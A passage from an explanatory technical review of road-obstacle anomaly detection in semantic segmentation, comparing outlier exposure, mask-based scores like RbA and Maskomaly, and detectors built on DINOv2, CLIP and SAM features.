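| With exposure | 81.5 | 1.0% | 38.9 | 85.4 | 1.2% | 58.8 |

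The gain is large on both datasets, and it can't come from a better backbone. But the training also lowered mIoU by about 2 points, from 83 percent. Shoeb and colleagues consider such losses highly undesirable, because unknown objects are rare while poorer segmentation affects every frame.

### Filtering out false regions

Thresholding the entropy map still produces many false regions, so Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk added a second model, a meta-classifier, to remove them. It receives 83 numbers for each region, including the mean and variance of the entropy, the region's size, shape and position, and the classes predicted around it. A logistic regression uses these to estimate the probability that the region touches a real obstacle.

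The table shows the results on the 1,203 LostAndFound test images when the threshold is 30 percent of the maximum entropy. An obstacle counts as found if at least one flagged pixel touches it.

| Network | False regions | Missed obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,349 | 218 |
| Ordinary, filtered | 412 | 302 |
| With exposure | 8,068 | 191 |
| With exposure, filtered | 290 | 308 |

The filter removed 96 percent of the exposed network's false regions but caused it to miss 117 more obstacles. At this threshold, most of the improvement comes from the filter, since the ordinary network does almost as well once filtered. Exposure helps more at a threshold of 50 percent, where the exposed network misses 447 obstacles after filtering, compared with 686 for the ordinary network.

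The filter would probably do worse on new roads. Its developers tested it on each LostAndFound region after training it on the others, which often included near copies of the test region from neighbouring video frames.

### PEBAL, DenseHybrid and Residual Pattern Learning

Later detectors mostly replace entropy with energy, which is computed directly from the logits:

E = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₉))

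A large logit for any class makes the energy strongly negative, so this score behaves much like the negated maximum logit. It should be low on familiar pixels and high on unknown ones.

PEBAL, the detector by Tian and colleagues, trains a network to give street pixels an energy below −12 and stand-in pixels an energy above −6. It also adds a twentieth output that lets the network abstain from choosing a known class. Abstaining earns partial credit during training, which PEBAL divides by the square of the energy. The divisor is 144 at an energy of −12 and 36 at −6, so abstaining earns more credit on pixels that already seem unfamiliar. After training, only the energy serves as the anomaly score. On LostAndFound, energy training alone reached an AP of 70.2 and an FPR95 of 8.9 percent, and adding abstention improved these to 77.2 and 1.2 percent.

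Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022), in *DenseHybrid*, combine the energy with a small classifier that estimates P_out, the probability that a pixel belongs to a stand-in:

s = log P_out + E

DenseHybrid treats the sum inside the energy formula as an unnormalised density, a measure of how common such a pixel is in normal data, and combines it with a classifier. The classifier can fail on objects unlike any stand-in, while density models sometimes rate unknown objects as more common than familiar ones. On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, the classifier alone had an AP of 42.9, the density alone 60.5 and the combination 63.8. The additions take only 2.8 milliseconds per two-megapixel image. DenseHybrid also remains accurate at a distance. On LostAndFound, its AP fell from 91 at 5 to 10 metres to 82 at 45 to 50 metres, while SynBoost's fell from 94 to 53.

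*Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) presents Residual Pattern Learning (RPL), which leaves the segmentation network unchanged and trains a module beside it. The module computes a correction from the network's intermediate features and adds it to them just before the final layers. The uncorrected features still produce the known-class labels, while the corrected ones produce the energy score. The module learns to raise the energy on stand-in pixels without changing the network's output on street pixels.

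RPL also learns to give stand-in pixels similar features whether the object appears in a Cityscapes street or in its original COCO photograph, which is meant to help when the surroundings change. On the web photographs of RoadAnomaly, this raised AP from 63.0 to 71.6 and cut FPR95 from 31 to 18 percent.

Liu, Ding and colleagues report that entropy maximization lowers mIoU by 0.95 points and PEBAL lowers it by 1.27, while RPL does not lower it. Tian and colleagues had reported a smaller loss for PEBAL, between 0.2 and 0.7 points. Even with RPL, false alarms can overwrite correct labels.

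### Is it still detecting the unknown?

Exposure improves the scores, but it is less clear what the network has learned. The main objection can be set out in steps:

1. An anomaly detector is supposed to respond to objects that were absent from its training.
2. Exposure adds many objects from outside the 19 classes to the training data and labels them as unknown.
3. The loss rewards the network for telling these objects apart from street scenes. No part of it deals with objects that resemble neither.
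4. The objects in the tests often resemble the stand-ins.
5. A high test score may therefore mean that the network has learned one more class, roughly "things found in COCO", and not that it detects novelty.

Shoeb and colleagues raise the same doubt about objects used in training, asking, "are these samples still truly OoD?" They also warn that the network may overfit to the stand-in objects.

The fourth step is at least partly true. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk acknowledge that the dogs in their test data share visual features with the cats among their stand-ins. COCO also has categories for sheep, cows and horses, the kind of animals that appear in web photographs of road anomalies. Tian and colleagues removed COCO images containing objects from their validation and test sets, but this does not remove all other objects that look similar.

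The choice of stand-ins can also greatly affect detection. Before using COCO, Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk tried using the void objects in Cityscapes as stand-ins. The network got better at detecting void objects in other Cityscapes images, but its AP on LostAndFound fell from 46 to 17 because it also became uncertain about many ordinary pixels. They blame the limited variety of the void objects.

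#### Objects or pasting marks?

The network may also learn to detect the pasting itself. Comparing its results on the pasted and real objects in Fishyscapes is a rough check for this. FPR95 suits this comparison better than AP because it does not depend on how rare the anomalies are.

| Detector | Stand-ins in training | FPR95, pasted objects | FPR95, real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised maximum logit | none | 19.6% | 21.5% |
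| Entropy maximization | complete photographs | 8.6% | 35.1% |
| PEBAL | pasted | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| DenseHybrid | pasted | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| RPL | pasted | 0.5% | 2.3% |

PEBAL and RPL do far better on pasted objects, as expected if they had learned to detect pasting marks. But entropy maximization also does far better on them, and it was trained on complete photographs, which have no seams between object and street. DenseHybrid was trained on pasted objects, yet its two results are almost the same. Pasting marks may contribute, but they don't explain this pattern well. The objects' size and similarity to COCO categories are at least as plausible explanations.

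#### The case for a general sense of objects

Shoeb and colleagues also give the main reply to the objection. They say that stand-ins may teach the network a broad notion of "objectness". That could be enough for braking, where it makes no difference whether an obstacle is new to the network or resembles something from COCO.

The best evidence for this reply is an experiment in which Tian and colleagues trained PEBAL on randomly chosen subsets of the COCO classes. With 1 percent of the classes, meaning a single class such as clock, laptop or dining table, PEBAL reached an average AP of 53.6 on the real obstacles of Fishyscapes. With 75 percent, it reached 57.9. The plain energy score without exposure reached only 16.1 on the same kind of network. Training on clocks evidently helps a network find crates and tyres, which is hard to explain if it only recognises the categories it was shown.

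Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, found a similar effect with a detector that draws bounding boxes around objects. They used an image generator to add unusual objects to street scenes and trained the detector to recognize them as an extra class. It then detected 474 of the 557 real objects in the RoadObstacle21 images, compared with 142 for a detector trained only on known classes. False detections also rose, from 144 to 471. According to Ilyas and colleagues, accurate labels for the added objects mattered more than how many there were or what they depicted.

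This finding might also explain why the void objects worked so badly while a single COCO class was enough. COCO objects have clean outlines and stand out from a street, but void regions also include clutter and patches of ground that resemble ordinary scenery. A network trained to be uncertain about such areas would also have trouble with normal roads.

The evidence favours the reply for compact objects on a road, but the objection still holds for stronger claims about detecting anything new. COCO consists of distinct, countable things, and a network that learns what an object is from them may not detect spilled gravel or a hole in the asphalt. Learning to recognise objects also doesn't teach a network which unfamiliar road surfaces are harmless, and PEBAL, for example, performs very badly on RoadObstacle21.

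Detectors can also do well without exposure. In the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, PixOOD, which uses DINOv2 features without stand-ins, has an AP of 88.9 on RoadObstacle21 and 85.1 on LostAndFound-NoKnown. Its AP is higher than the exposed DINOv2 network's on the first dataset and about equal on the second, but its FPR95 on LostAndFound-NoKnown is worse, at 4.5 percent compared with 1.2. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists another detector without exposure, cDNP, with an AP of 85.6 on RoadAnomaly, compared with 71.6 for RPL. The underlying networks differ, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of exposure.

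### More realistic training scenes

If crude pasting holds detectors back, more realistic scenes should help. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ClimaOoD*, criticise pasted objects for not matching the brightness and colour of the street, and earlier generated ones for appearing in impossible places or at the wrong size. Their own method produces each training image in four steps:

1. An image generator creates a street scene from a map of class labels and a text description of the place, weather and time of day. The label map fixes the layout, so one street can appear in sunshine, fog or snow.
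2. A placement network proposes boxes for the objects. It learns from boxes placed in the drivable area and scaled for perspective, so that nearby objects appear larger.
3. The generator fills a box with an object named in the text, such as a dog or a sofa, taking the surrounding scene into account.
4. A segmentation model outlines the new object to produce its label.

The resulting training set has 10,230 images with 93 types of object, in six kinds of weather and six kinds of place, including motorways and tunnels. Liu, Li and colleagues used it to train RPL and three mask-based detectors (RbA, Mask2Anomaly and UNO). The table shows each detector's AP with its original training data and with ClimaOoD.

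| Detector | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | RoadAnomaly | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 78.3 → 81.3 | 88.6 → 90.5 | 89.4 → 91.3 | 98.4 → 98.0 |
| RPL | 70.6 → 75.9 | 71.6 → 78.9 | 88.5 → 91.1 | 96.7 → 97.5 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 69.5 → 74.2 | 80.1 → 83.7 | 95.5 → 95.0 | 92.8 → 95.3 |
| UNO | 74.5 → 80.1 | 87.2 → 89.8 | 90.3 → 92.0 | 80.1 → 84.4 |

AP rose in 14 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.9 points on average across all 16. The paper reports an average gain of 3.25 points, which does not match its own table. The results in the two right-hand columns seem to come from the benchmark's small public validation sets, because RPL's original scores in those columns nearly match the ones its developers reported for these sets. On the hidden RoadObstacle21 test images, RPL had an AP of only 85.9.

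In a test with training sets of equal size, about half of RPL's improvement on RoadAnomaly21 came from more varied scenery rather than realistic objects. Its AP rose from 88.5 to 89.8 with generated city streets in clear weather, and to 91.1 with all places and weather conditions. RbA's AP on RoadObstacle21 fell slightly in the same test, which Liu, Li and colleagues attribute to object size. Anomalies fill 2.4 percent of the average image in the ClimaOoD test set, which was selected from the training images, but only 0.12 percent in RoadObstacle21.

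Generated objects can be mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues found that when they used a generator to replace a car with an object such as a penguin, it sometimes produced another car. Training on such an image would teach the detector to treat cars as unknown objects. They used a second model to check each result and restored the original picture where the replacement had failed, leaving 11 percent fewer unknown objects than they had tried to create.

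## Rejecting pixels that no known-class mask claims

Three of the four detectors retrained on ClimaOoD images (RbA, Mask2Anomaly and UNO) build on Mask2Former, a segmentation network that predicts whole regions instead of classifying pixels one at a time. Such a network can leave part of an image without assigning it to any known class, which can indicate an unknown object even if the network wasn't trained on stand-ins for such objects.

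### Whole masks with class labels

Mask2Former usually has 100 object queries, which are lists of numbers learned in training. Each query produces one region. The network processes an image in three steps:

1. A backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, and a decoder compute features for every pixel.
2. Each query produces a mask, with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, and one set of class probabilities for the whole mask. The options are the 19 known classes and "no object".
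3. The network weights the masks by their class probabilities and adds them up, which gives every pixel a score for each class.

If mᵢ is the value of mask i at a pixel and pᵢ(k) is the probability that the mask shows class k, the pixel's score for class k is

qₖ = Σᵢ pᵢ(k) · mᵢ

Suppose one mask has a 98 percent probability of being road. On the open lane its value is 0.99, so it adds 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.97 to the road score. At the crate its value is only 0.10, so it adds about 0.10. If no other mask covers the crate, the scores for all classes stay low there. A per-pixel softmax cannot leave a pixel unclaimed in this way, because its class scores always sum to 1.

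During training, an algorithm pairs each labelled region with one query, and the unpaired queries learn to predict "no object". Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, found that queries specialise as a result. When they tested a Cityscapes-trained network on BDD100K images, a single query made most of the confident predictions for each known class. Switching off all the other queries hardly changed segmentation quality for most classes and reduced it only for rare ones such as train, truck and bus. Each specialised query therefore works much like a yes-or-no detector for its class.

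### The RbA score

RbA stands for "rejected by all". If the known classes exclude one another, the probability that a pixel belongs to none of them is

P(unknown) = 1 − Σₖ σ(qₖ)

where σ converts a class score into a value between 0 and 1. Nayal and colleagues use the function tanh for this, which hardly changes small scores but compresses larger ones. They also drop the constant 1, since it does not affect the ranking of pixels:

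RbA = −Σₖ tanh(qₖ)

The result can rank pixels, but it is not a true probability because overlapping masks can push the sum above one. The table shows an example with three classes (road, sidewalk and car).

| Pixel | Class scores | Highest score, sign reversed | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | −0.97 | −0.78 |
| Crate | 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Kerb | 0.50, 0.45, 0.02 | −0.50 | −0.90 |

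Both scores rank the crate pixel as the most anomalous. They differ at the kerb, where the road and sidewalk masks each have a moderate value. Using the highest class score ranks the kerb as more anomalous than the open road, which produces the bright outlines described earlier. RbA adds the two moderate scores, so it ranks the kerb as even less anomalous than the road. It also lowers the anomaly score of distant or cluttered background if several masks weakly cover it.

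### Masks or a better backbone?

RbA scores far higher than the older uncertainty methods, but it also uses a more modern backbone. Results from Nayal and colleagues roughly separate the effect of the method from that of the backbone. None of the detectors in the table was trained on stand-in anomalies, and the per-pixel network has the same ResNet-101 backbone as the second row.

| Network | Score | RoadAnomaly AP | FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost & Found AP | FPR95 |
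|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel, ResNet-101 | Maximum logit | 24.4 | 64.9% | 18.8 | 38.1% |
| Mask2Former, ResNet-101 | RbA | 38.1 | 82.7% | 30.1 | 26.3% |
| Mask2Former, Swin-B | Highest class score | 77.3 | 16.9% | 58.5 | 22.1% |
| Mask2Former, Swin-B | RbA | 78.5 | 11.8% | 61.0 | 10.6% |

With the same backbone, masks and RbA together raise AP by 11 to 14 points. Replacing ResNet-101 with Swin-B, a transformer, adds another 31 to 40 points. Using the RbA formula instead of the highest class score adds only 1 to 2 points of AP, but halves the false positive rate on Fishyscapes Lost & Found.

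Nayal and colleagues also trained RbA on pasted stand-in objects, changing only 0.21 percent of the network's parameters. On RoadObstacle21, this raised AP from 87.8 to 91.8 and component F1 from 50.4 to 60.9. They report that mIoU on the known classes fell only from 82.25 to 82.20 percent, whereas Shoeb and colleagues measured a loss of 2.5 points in their own experiments. The difference may come from the training setup, since Nayal and colleagues found that mIoU fell to 81.3 percent when stand-ins appeared more often and to 80.8 percent when training changed the whole network.

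### What Mask2Anomaly, EAM and UNO add

*Mask2Anomaly* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler score, one minus the highest class score, and instead changes the network and its training. In Mask2Former, each query attends only to pixels inside its own provisional mask, so an object outside all the masks gets little attention. Mask2Anomaly's first change is to add a second attention term for the pixels outside the mask. On the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, this change alone raised AP from 10.6 to 32.4 and cut FPR95 from 89 to 26 percent.

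The second change is contrastive training on pasted COCO objects. The network is trained to give a highest class score near 1 on street pixels and near 0 on the pasted objects, with a margin between the two groups. The choice of objects had little effect on the results. With two random sets of 300 COCO images, AP on the RoadObstacle21 validation images was 92.9 and 92.3, while DenseHybrid's was 66.9 and 79.6.

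Finally, a refinement step sets the anomaly score to zero wherever the network confidently predicts a background class other than road, such as building, vegetation or sky. This cut FPR95 from 24 to 9 percent and hardly changed AP. However, if the network confidently labelled a crate as wall, the step would erase the crate's anomaly score.

EAM combines outlier scores for whole regions, using both the mask and the pixel classifiers in the network. It also trains every mask to avoid the stand-ins. Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić (2023) report in *On Advantages of Mask-level Recognition for Outlier-aware Segmentation* that mask-level predictions help even without this training and that their score causes fewer false alarms at class borders. Without this training, though, EAM's FPR95 on RoadAnomaly21 was 94 percent, compared with 4 percent with it.

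UNO extends EAM with an extra query that learns to find the stand-in objects. Its final score combines the output of this query with the evidence that a pixel belongs to no known class.

The table shows how the four detectors compare on RoadObstacle21 in the survey by Shoeb and colleagues. All four trained on stand-ins.

| Detector | AP | FPR95 | Mean sIoU | Mean PPV | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
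| RbA | 95.1 | 0.08% | 53.3 | 59.1 | 57.4 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 93.2 | 0.20% | 55.7 | 75.4 | 68.2 |
| EAM | 92.9 | 0.52% | 65.9 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| UNO | 93.2 | 0.16% | 71.0 | 72.2 | 77.7 |

Mask2Anomaly, EAM and UNO score 11, 18 and 20 points higher than RbA on component F1, although their AP is about 2 points lower. Mask2Anomaly improves mainly on PPV, while UNO also covers the obstacles much better. Rai and colleagues report a larger gain over an unmodified network, with component F1 rising from 4.8 for plain Mask2Former to 69.8 for their own version.

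### When a known-class mask covers the obstacle

Known-class masks often claim unknown objects, contrary to what RbA assumes. Nayal and colleagues show images in which the network partly labels tractors and boats as cars or trucks, and labels distant animals as people. In another image, it confidently labels a toy car on the road as a car. That label is arguably correct, but the toy is still an obstacle, and they suggest that recognising it as one may require depth or scale information.

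Ackermann and Sakaridis found that on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, more than half of the anomalous pixels lie inside a known-class mask. Their detector, Maskomaly, therefore combines two maps, which it computes from an ordinary Mask2Former without retraining.

The reject map resembles RbA. It gives a pixel a low anomaly score if any known-class mask claims it confidently, and an extra step lowers the score where two such masks meet. The accept map uses masks that Mask2Former normally discards because it assigns them to no known class. Some queries turn out to mark unknown objects fairly consistently, although nobody trained them to do so. The accept map gives a pixel a high score if one of these queries claims it as "no object". The final score is

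s = 0.6 · reject + 0.4 · accept

On RoadAnomaly, each map alone reached an AP of about 46, and the two combined reached 63.2. Adding hand-picked masks of ambiguous ground areas to the known-class masks raised this to 70.9. On the hidden test images of RoadAnomaly21, Maskomaly reached an AP of 93.4, while RbA reached 86.1 without stand-ins and 94.5 with them.

### Looking for gaps in the road mask

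*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, published in July 2026, adds a search for road obstacles to Maskomaly. The method also runs without retraining:

1. It takes the mask of the 20th query, which marks the road, and keeps the pixels with a value of at least 0.5.
2. It traces the outline of this area and fills it in. Pixels inside the outline but missing from the road mask are gaps.
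3. It cuts out the part of the photograph at each gap and passes it to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP compares the cut-out with 19 descriptions of known classes, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road".
4. If no description gets a probability above 0.8, the method treats the gap as an anomaly and gives its pixels a score of 0.99. All other pixels keep their Maskomaly score.

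An obstacle can leave a gap in the road mask even if another known-class mask covers it. For example, if the network labels a crate as a car, Maskomaly's reject map gives the crate a low score, but it is still missing from the road mask and CLIP can correct the label. The method cannot find an obstacle that the road mask covers completely. It may also miss one at the edge of the road, which would dent the road mask's outline instead of leaving a gap inside it.

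CLIP can repeat the original problem on a smaller scale. Its probabilities over the 19 descriptions also add up to one, so even for a crate, all the probability is divided among them. An optional version adds descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road", which can receive some of that probability.

The table shows results on public images with labels. The Maskomaly results come from the paper's own rerun.

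| Dataset | Maskomaly AP | With gap search and CLIP | With prompts for unusual objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found (validation) | 17.2 | 67.4 | 75.0 |
| RoadObstacle21 (validation) | 88.5 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| RoadAnomaly21 (validation) | 94.1 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| RoadAnomaly | 73.2 | 75.3 | 75.6 |

The gain on Fishyscapes Lost & Found is very large, and FPR95 there also fell from 36 to 11 percent. With the extra prompts, the method's AP exceeds the 70.8 that RbA reached after training on stand-ins. Changes on the other three datasets were much smaller, and AP fell slightly on RoadAnomaly21. The large gain may therefore be due as much to Maskomaly's weakness on small obstacles as to the strength of the new steps. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* does not test the gap search without CLIP, so the contribution of each part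 is unclear. *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (2025) instead builds a CLIP-based model into the Mask2Anomaly architecture.

### Query numbers picked by hand

The road-gap method relies on query 20 for the road and on queries 49, 31, 83 and 32 for Maskomaly's accept map. These numbers are specific to one trained copy of Mask2Former. Training does not assign fixed roles to queries, so a retrained network would probably need new numbers. If a carmaker updated the network but kept the old numbers, the detector might look for gaps in a building's mask instead of the road's.

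The road query is easy to replace because developers can check which query's mask overlaps the road in ordinary labelled street images. The specialisation that Nayal and colleagues observed suggests they would find such a query.

The anomaly queries are a more serious problem, because choosing them requires labelled anomalies. Ackermann and Sakaridis chose theirs by measuring how well each mask overlapped the anomalies in the ten validation images of RoadAnomaly21. They call Maskomaly a zero-shot method, which is accurate only for its training. Because the queries were chosen using those ten images, Maskomaly's AP of 94.1 on them is not an independent test.

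Some evidence suggests that the approach carries over to other networks. Ackermann and Sakaridis found masks that overlapped the anomalies by more than 40 percent with four different backbones. Performance also changed little with the number of queries they selected. But ten images contain few kinds of objects, and a query that responds to animals and unusual vehicles may not respond to a plank.

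### One architecture and large backbones

Shoeb and colleagues criticise these detectors for depending on Mask2Former. RbA, for example, is hard to transfer to a per-pixel network because replacing the class scores with softmax probabilities would make an uncertain pixel look more familiar than a certain one. A pixel with 100 percent for road would get an RbA of −0.76, while one with its probability spread evenly over all 19 classes would get −1.00. A carmaker with a different segmentation network would therefore have to replace it or run Mask2Former alongside it.

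Model size is the other problem. The versions of RbA, EAM and UNO in the survey use Swin-L, a backbone with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in a vehicle. Maskomaly and the road-gap method also use Swin-L in their main tests.

Mask2Anomaly is an exception. It uses the much smaller ResNet-50, freezes its pretrained weights and trains only 23 million parameters, yet Rai and colleagues report an AP of 93.3 on RoadObstacle21. A large backbone is evidently not essential, but smaller ones seem to depend more on changes to the network and its training. In the same paper, plain Mask2Former with ResNet-50 had an AP of only 10.6 on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, against 69.4 for the full Mask2Anomaly.

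## Using large pretrained vision models

RbA, UNO and similar detectors put a large backbone inside a segmentation network trained on the known classes. Other detectors directly use the features of a general-purpose vision model with frozen weights. Developers measure which features normally occur in each known class, and the detector flags image regions whose features are unlikely for every known class.

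### Why embedding density failed

Blum and colleagues tried this in 2019 with learned embedding density, the feature-density detector from earlier sections. It takes the features of an ordinary segmentation network and estimates their density with a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible steps that turns a feature vector z into a vector u with a simple bell-curve distribution. The density of z then follows from the density of u:

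p(z) = p_U(u) · |det(∂u/∂z)|

The second factor corrects for how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around z. Suppose a single feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on road pixels. The flow could learn u = (z − 10)/2, which makes the second factor 0.5. A road pixel with z = 10 would have a density of 0.2, and a crate pixel with z = 18 would have a density of about 0.00007. The anomaly score, −log p(z), would be 1.6 for the road pixel and 9.6 for the crate pixel.

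The component scores in Shoeb and colleagues' survey suggest why this detector's AP on RoadObstacle21 was only 0.8. Its mean sIoU was 35.6, well above the softmax score's 19.7, but its mean PPV was only 2.9. The detector evidently responded to many obstacles, but also to a lot of harmless road.

Domain shift partly explains this, because the features come from a network trained on Cityscapes, but density itself also has problems. Density estimates tend to rate some unknown objects as more common than familiar ones, and Shoeb and colleagues point out that rare examples of known classes also have a low density. FlowEneDet, a later detector that also uses a flow, learns from both the pixels that the segmentation network got wrong and those it got right. It reached an AP of 73.7 on RoadObstacle21, so flows can work on that dataset when the training signal goes beyond density.

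### What better features change

*DINOv2* (2023) presents a vision transformer that learns from unlabeled photographs. The model divides an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a set of features for each patch (1,024 numbers in the large version). These features separate the main object in a picture from its background and match corresponding parts of objects across different poses and styles, although the model was not trained to find parts. A patch showing a crate should therefore have different features from a patch showing asphalt, even if no driving dataset contains a crate.

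DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), a paper on industrial inspection, uses the smallest DINOv3 transformer, which has 21 million parameters, and describes its patch features as spatially distinctive.

Delić and colleagues measured how much the features matter by fitting the same kind of flow to different frozen backbones. The table gives averages over RoadAnomaly and the validation images of the two Fishyscapes datasets. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs.

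| Backbone | Pretraining | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | ImageNet labels | 27.6 | 36.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 51.9 | 17.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | DINOv3 | 68.7 | 7.8% |
| ViT-L | DINOv2 | 74.3 | 8.8% |
| ViT-L | DINOv3 | 77.5 | 3.4% |

The two ConvNeXt-L rows have the same architecture, so the 17-point gain comes from pretraining. The comparison does not show whether the lack of labels or the larger and more varied set of images caused it.

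Small obstacles remain difficult even with better features. *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects* (Nayal, Shoeb and Güney, 2024) modelled each known class as a mixture of bell curves. Switching from Swin-B to DINOv2 features raised AP from 32.3 to 64.8 on RoadAnomaly, but only from 5.5 to 15.0 on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images. Based on a test with space robotics images, *FlowCLAS* (2024) suggests that plain flows may not suit such rich features. Its detector adds stand-in objects and contrastive training.

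### PixOOD uses no stand-in objects

In *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation* (Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues, 2023), the researchers argued for using a general pretrained model instead of one trained only on the known classes. Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2024), in *PixOOD*, applied this idea to pixels. de Martino and colleagues, who built a faster version, describe the steps:

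1. DINOv2 computes the features of each patch.
2. For each known class, training condenses the features of labelled patches into 1,000 typical examples, or prototypes. The road class can thus have separate prototypes for asphalt, cobblestones and painted markings.
3. A new patch gets two numbers per class, one from a small classification network and one from a comparison with the prototypes.
4. A statistical test compares how likely this pair of numbers is for the class and for an unknown object. PixOOD converts the result into a percentile among the training patches of that class. A patch counts as anomalous if no class explains it well.

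The percentile helps developers choose a threshold. If they set the threshold at the 1st percentile for a class, about 1 percent of that class's training patches fall below it, so they can estimate the false alarm rate without labelled anomalies. The estimate holds only if new roads resemble the training images.

PixOOD's AP of 88.9 on RoadObstacle21 is far above that of embedding density, but its component F1 is only 50.8. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, its mean PPV is 78.5 and its mean sIoU 30.2, so the flagged regions mostly lie on real obstacles but cover them poorly. Delić and colleagues attribute this to the patches, which make small anomalies hard to locate. A patch covers 196 pixels at full resolution, while the smallest obstacle in RoadObstacle21 covers 18.

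PixOOD also does much worse away from the road surface, with an AP of 68.9 and an FPR95 of 54 percent on RoadAnomaly21. Its published AP on the older RoadAnomaly images ranges from 66.4, measured by Delić and colleagues, to 96.4 in another comparison. The higher value may have been computed only on road pixels.

### Comparing two explanations

A low density shows only that a patch is unusual for the known classes. A likelihood ratio also considers how well the patch fits a model of unknown objects:

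LR(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

Here x is the feature vector of a patch or pixel, p_in is its density among known classes, and p_out is its density among unknown objects. If both densities are correct, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other test misses fewer unknowns at the same false alarm rate. Developers cannot know the true p_out, so they estimate it from stand-in objects.

Nayal and colleagues do this with a small add-on called the unknown estimation module (UEM). They first train a segmentation network on top of frozen DINOv2 features, then freeze that network too. Next they paste COCO objects into street images and train UEM to estimate both densities. The score combines UEM's estimates with the highest known-class logit F_k:

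s = log p_out(x) − log p_in(x) − maxₖ F_k(x)

Suppose the three terms are −6, 2 and 8 for open road, and 1, −1 and 5 for a crate that the network labels as road. The road scores −16 and the crate scores −3, so the crate ranks as more anomalous despite its strong road logit. UEM adds 788,000 parameters to a 101-million-parameter network and cannot change the known-class labels.

The next table shows how each part of the ratio performs on DINOv2 features.

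| Score | RoadAnomaly AP | FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost & Found AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-class density | 64.8 | 28.3% | 15.0 | 40.7% |
| UEM's outlier estimate | 88.5 | 13.6% | 63.5 | 3.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 92.9 | 9.0% | 79.0 | 1.6% |

Most of UEM's improvement over the density estimate comes from the stand-ins, so UEM is still a form of outlier exposure and is open to the same doubts. But combining the two estimates adds another 15 points on the small obstacles.

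Nayal and colleagues also tried DINOv2 with older scoring methods. PEBAL's AP rose from 45.1 to 93.0 on RoadAnomaly but fell from 58.8 to 51.1 on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. RbA's AP rose by 4 points on the first dataset and fell by 21 on the second. They attribute RbA's fall to the removal of Mask2Former, because RbA's score was designed for Mask2Former's queries.

#### Allowing for poor stand-ins

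A classifier can estimate the ratio without modelling either density. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the fact that, if known and unknown examples are equally common,

p_out(x) / p_in(x) = P(unknown | x) / P(known | x)

They found that an ordinary classifier becomes overconfident on features unlike its training data. Their version instead outputs two amounts of evidence, e_out and e_in, and uses the score

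s = (e_out + 1) / (e_in + 1)

With evidence of 98 for unknown and 0 for known, the score is 99. With weak evidence, such as 0.5 for unknown and 0 for known, the score is 1.5, close to the neutral value of 1.

Rare examples of known classes can also have unfamiliar features, so it can make sense for an anomaly detector to lower the score of very unfamiliar features. This change helped in every test. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, AP rose from 73.7 to 80.9 and FPR95 fell from 6.6 to 1.2 percent compared with an ordinary classifier on the same features.

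Hölle and colleagues report the lowest average FPR95 of the methods they compare, 2.5 percent over five datasets, but this claim does not hold. Their table gives UNO's average as 3.5 percent, although UNO's four listed values average 2.4. Their own detector averages 2.8 on the same four datasets. Features from layers 16 and 21 of DINOv2's 24 layers worked best for them, and the last layer was less useful. Delić and colleagues, however, got better results from the last layer of DINOv3 than from an intermediate one.

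### Scoring whole segments

Per-pixel anomaly scores often produce ragged masks. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* applies the likelihood ratio to whole segments instead of individual pixels. The segments come from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which was trained on over a billion masks in 11 million images. SAM takes a prompt, such as a point in the image, and returns a mask of whatever is there.

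The method prompts SAM at evenly spaced points, discards duplicates and masks outside the road, and takes 2,048 features for each remaining segment. It compares these with 10,000 stored segments of free road and 10,000 of obstacles. A segment counts as an obstacle if the five most similar stored obstacle segments are, on average, at least as similar to it as the five most similar road segments. This rule needs no tuned threshold. The stored obstacles come from an internal dataset of real, labelled road obstacles, which is an advantage over detectors trained on pasted COCO objects.

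The nearest-neighbour rule also worked better than fitted densities. Normalizing flows separated the training segments most clearly but reached a component F1 of 62.7 on RoadObstacle21, compared with 78.4 for nearest neighbours.

#### An object without a prompt

SAM returns masks only for the prompts it gets. If the prompt points are 64 pixels apart horizontally and 32 vertically, a box 20 pixels wide can lie between them. Every nearby prompt then lands on asphalt, and SAM returns a mask of the road. The box has no segment to compare with the stored obstacles, so the method treats its pixels as free road.

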